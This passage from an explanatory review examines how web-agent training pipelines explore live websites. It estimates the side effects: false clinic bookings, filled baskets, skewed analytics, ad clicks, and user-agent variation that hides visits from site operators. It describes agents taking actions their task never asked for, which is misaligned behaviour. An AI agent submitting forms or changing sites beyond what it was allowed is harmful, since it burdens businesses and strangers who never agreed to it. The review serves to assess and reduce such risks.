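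The other two pipelines write the task before the agent acts. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, which starts with a million prominent sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model rejected 85% of the sites and wrote one task for each of the remaining 150,000, and an agent then attempted the tasks.

*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same archive and runs up to 300 browsers at once. A model proposes three tasks for each page and chooses the one that seems most feasible, and then an agent attempts it.

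A 2025 pipeline of similar size, FaraGen, produced 145,000 trajectories across 70,000 web domains, according to *AutoSurfer* (2026).

### What the task filters miss

Filtering tasks can't protect a site from an agent that acts before anyone has written a task. By the time the model describes a step as "submit the contact form", the agent has already submitted it. NNetNav rightly applies its ban on submitting content to the agent's actions. Explorer has a similar problem because its tasks change, so a filter that approved "find today's deals" would not have checked the later step to the checkout.

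Even when an agent starts with a task, it may do something the task didn't ask for. Trabucco and colleagues told the model that writes the tasks to avoid anything that changes the web, but the agent that attempts the tasks can use every function of the browser-control software.

Their filter also judges a site by its address alone. In a test with 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable sites, the model they used rejected all the unsuitable ones, along with 15 of the suitable ones. This is a good result, but with a sample of 50, the true share of unsuitable sites that the filter lets through could still be as high as about 6%.

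Bans on logins and payments also leave a gap. Pahuja and colleagues say that their agents make no actual bookings, because they stop when a site requires a login or payment. But many small businesses take bookings without either. If the clinic's public page requires only a name and a phone number, an agent could book the 10:00 slot for an invented patient without breaking the rules of Explorer or BrowserForge, and the receptionist would find out only when nobody came.

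### How many changes a low error rate produces

GUI-ReWalk's dataset of phone and desktop trajectories, described earlier, gives a sense of the scale:

50,000 trajectories × 22.5 steps = 1,125,000 actions

If 0.1% of these actions changed something, there would be 1,125 changes. The 0.1% rate is an assumption because the published figures don't include one, so the table below also shows results for rates ten times lower and higher. The action counts are estimates. The Explorer count assumes that failed runs were as long as successful ones, the InSTA count assumes that every agent used all 10 actions, and the NNetNav count leaves out discarded runs.

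| Pipeline | Actions on live sites | Changes at 0.01% | Changes at 0.1% | Changes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav | About 54,000 | 5 | 54 | 540 |
| Explorer | About 1,350,000 | 135 | 1,350 | 13,500 |
| InSTA | At most 1,500,000 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| BrowserForge | About 1,790,000 | 179 | 1,790 | 17,900 |

NNetNav and BrowserForge would spread their changes differently across sites. At the 0.1% rate, NNetNav would make an average of 3.6 changes on each of its 15 sites, most of which belong to large organisations such as Amazon and the BBC. BrowserForge would change fewer than one site in a hundred, but any of those could belong to a small business such as a clinic, where a false booking would matter more than at Amazon.

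The kind of action also matters. About 57% of the actions in Explorer's successful trajectories were clicks, 29% were scrolls and 9% were typing. Scrolling almost never changes anything on a website, so if 0.1% of all actions caused changes and all of those were clicks, about one click in 570 would cause a change.

Discarding failed runs improves the training data but doesn't undo what those runs did to the sites. Tang and colleagues kept about 30% of their steps after checking and trained on 200,000 of those, so their agents took about nine live actions for each one used in training. InSTA kept one trajectory in 20.

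Developers also have a reason to collect more data, because Tang and colleagues found that their model kept improving as they added more, with no sign of levelling off. Common Crawl lists more than 300 million hosts. If agents took 8.8 actions on each, BrowserForge's average, and 0.1% of those actions changed something, they would make about 2.6 million changes.

### What site operators might notice

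The developers report how much traffic they sent but don't measure how it affected the sites. The evidence for the four pipelines above therefore covers load and blocking, while other effects are plausible but unmeasured.

**Load.** Explorer collected its data in about 50 hours, averaging seven or eight actions a second across all its sites and fewer than 30 actions per address. InSTA's agents spent about 30 seconds on each site, as a single human visitor often does. NNetNav concentrated on far fewer sites, but it ran at most 10 agents at once and paused for half a second between actions, so it could take at most 20 actions a second. The real rate was probably much lower because a language model had to choose each action.

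Designs like these probably put negligible load on websites, but Trabucco and colleagues warn that agents training continuously on live sites could take bandwidth from real users.

An agent can often submit contact forms, newsletter sign-ups and free bookings without an account. If it enters an invented email address in a newsletter form, the confirmation message may go to a stranger. The documented precedent for such side effects is Google's Web Accelerator, which deleted customers' data in 2005 just by following links.

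**Abandoned baskets and held stock.** Explorer's sample tasks include buying a sofa from IKEA and starting to reserve a rental truck. Its checker counts such a task as successful if only the login and payment are missing, so successful purchase tasks end in abandoned baskets by design. Pahuja and colleagues also mention that a run can fail the check if the agent browses products but does nothing to show it intends to buy, such as adding one to the cart. The check therefore favours trajectories that fill baskets. Most shops lose nothing when a visitor abandons a basket, but a ticket seller may hold seats for several minutes once someone starts to check out.

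Repeated clicks could make this worse. Tang and colleagues examined 100 runs of their trained model on live websites and found that in 29 the model had clicked the same point at least four times with no change on the page. If that point were an "Add to basket" button and the basket's counter were out of view, the shop would record four items.

**Distorted analytics.** Trabucco and colleagues warn that agents visiting online shops can affect the statistics that companies use for pricing and product decisions, so they limited InSTA to one task per site. The effect is larger on sites with less traffic. Suppose the clinic's public page gets 40 visits a day and two lead to bookings, a rate of 5%. Four agent visits without a booking would lower the rate to about 4.5%, and the clinic might conclude that a new page design had put patients off.

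Clicking an ad often costs the advertiser money, and none of the rules in the first table mentions ads. The phone explorer by Han and colleagues skipped ads to save steps, and a web pipeline could do the same to protect advertisers.

All four pipelines try to stop agents from creating accounts, so new accounts are probably rare. An agent could still create one by accident if a shop opens an account for everyone who starts to check out.

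### Why agents are starting to explore more deeply

*AutoSurfer* criticises earlier pipelines for shallow exploration that misses functions inside menus, and notes that Explorer collected fewer than two trajectories per website on average. Its agent explores each site breadth-first. *SynthAgent* (2025) sorts the controls on a page by function and gives each category its own exploration budget, so that one crowded area doesn't use up all the clicks.

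Deeper exploration probably produces better training data, but it conflicts with InSTA's main safeguard of doing very little on each site. If the clinic's page has 40 links to different days and one "Book" button, an agent that picks a control at random presses "Book" about once in 41 tries. An agent that first picks one of the two categories at random, then a control within it, presses "Book" about half the time. A pipeline that explores by category therefore needs a stricter check on individual actions than one that clicks at random.

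### Terms, crawling rules and blocking

Many sites forbid automated access in their terms of service, but few pipeline developers could read the terms of every site their agents visit. At five minutes per site, reading them for BrowserForge's 203,238 sites would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A language model could read them instead, but if it misread a site's terms, the agents could explore the site against its operator's wishes.

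A simpler signal is robots.txt, a file in which an operator lists the addresses that automated programs should not visit, though compliance is voluntary. The file is also better suited to programs that read pages than to agents that press buttons, because its rules apply to addresses, and a clinic may have its opening hours and booking form on the same page. Similarly, a site's presence in Common Crawl shows that a crawler could read it, but not that the operator would accept form submissions from an agent.

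Operators can also block agents, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Explorer's agents stop when they meet one, and InSTA discards the trajectory. Of the 100 runs that Tang and colleagues examined, nine ran into a block. When collecting data, they first tested which sites their own computers could open and dropped the rest.

They also varied the language, the screen size and the "user agent", the text with which a browser identifies itself, to get a wider range of page layouts. This would also make it harder for a site's operator to see from the visitor log that the visits came from one project. A fixed user agent with a contact address would let the operator block the AI agents or complain.

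Developers have responded to these concerns in different ways:

- *GTA* (2026) reports that its scripts followed each site's robots.txt, visited only public pages, and used rate limits and random delays.
- Pahuja and colleagues spread their agents across sites and checked a sample of trajectories against the sites' access policies.
- *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on the live web, uses tasks such as searching and comparing, and leaves out purchases and form submissions.
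- *SynWeaver* (2026) avoids other people's sites unless it has permission. Its experiments ran on benchmarks and self-hosted websites.

Keeping an agent to public pages deals with privacy, and rate limits deal with load, but neither stops the agent from submitting forms that don't require an account. Only limits on the agent's actions address that, though an agent restricted to reading and searching can't learn how to complete a booking.

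Trabucco and colleagues suggest that operators state their own limits in a standard format called agents.txt. It would specify how fast an agent may act, how many actions it may take, which pages it may use and which data it may see. An operator could also direct agents to a "playground", a copy of the site's main functions with simulated data. For the clinic's provider, a playground would be much like the test mode described earlier, but open to every developer's agents. The proposal depends on operators doing extra work for developers who may never contact them. It would make the most sense for a company that wants agents to use its site well.

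### Copies, generated sites and simulated pages

Developers can avoid live sites by training agents somewhere else. Each substitute leaves out a different part of the real web.

| Training ground | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted copy | The developer runs real website software with its own database | Most of the web's variety, and special features of commercial sites |
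| Generated site | A program designs a new website and finds routes through it | Anything the design didn't include, such as odd layouts and old code |
| Simulated pages | A model writes the page that it expects to follow each action | Hidden rules, and reliable memory of earlier changes |

Agents can post, buy and delete freely on self-hosted copies of websites, such as WebArena's, because the developer can reset the site afterwards. NNetNav collected data from 15 live sites and five of WebArena's copies. Murty and colleagues trained the same small model on each set and on both together, which allows a direct comparison.

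| Training data | Success on live sites | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena copies only | 28.1% | 16.3% |
| Live sites only | 35.2% | 9.5% |
| Both | 34.1% | 14.9% |

Training on live sites gave an advantage of 7.1 points on live sites, or about 40 of the 557 test tasks. But the model had practised on the sites used in the test, so some of this advantage comes from knowing those sites. WebArena shows the same pattern in reverse. Copies do lack some features of live sites, though. When Murty and colleagues added live-site data to the WebArena data, success on WebArena's own map site fell from 15.6% to 10.9%. They think this is probably because Google Maps understands loosely worded searches, while WebArena's map needs more careful wording.

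**Generated sites** can supply more variety than a handful of copied ones. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) builds them from finite state machines, which list the states a site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A program searches this list for routes, replays each one in a real browser and discards any that fail. A language model then writes a task for each remaining route, so the tasks are again written after the fact, but without a live site. As with the rebuilt services described earlier, an agent trained this way meets only behaviour that a person or a model put into the design.

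Agents can collect training data on simulated pages without visiting a website. In *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an agent proposes at least three actions, and a world model writes the accessibility tree of the page that each would lead to. Another model scores the results, and the search continues from the most promising page. The agent can also freely back out of a wrong step, and the system saves some of these recoveries as training examples. On a live site, the agent would have to carry out every action to compare the results.

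The simulation can misrepresent the effects of actions that change a site's state. To keep pages consistent, it stores each page under its address and shows the stored version whenever the agent returns. If an agent opened the empty basket in a simulated shop, added a lamp and went back to the same address, the basket would still be empty. Agents may learn to navigate well this way, but they would get poor practice in checking whether a change took effect.

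Gao and colleagues report a success rate of 20.15% after training on about 4,000 simulated trajectories, compared with 18.66% for a model trained on 7,400 trajectories from OS-Genesis. Both percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, so the difference would be 27 tasks against 25, too small to show that simulation is better. The more interesting result is that the model trained on simulated data needed only about half as many trajectories. Gao and colleagues call the OS-Genesis data "real-world", but it came from an emulator and private websites, so the result doesn't show how training on simulated pages compares with training on live ones.

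Developers can train an agent on both live sites and copies. Murty and colleagues' third model, which was trained this way, came within 1.1 points of the best result on live sites and within 1.4 points of the best on WebArena. Their agents could not log in or submit content on the live sites, so the examples of posting and commenting presumably came from the copies. Using both sources loses little performance and keeps most of the risky actions away from other people's websites.
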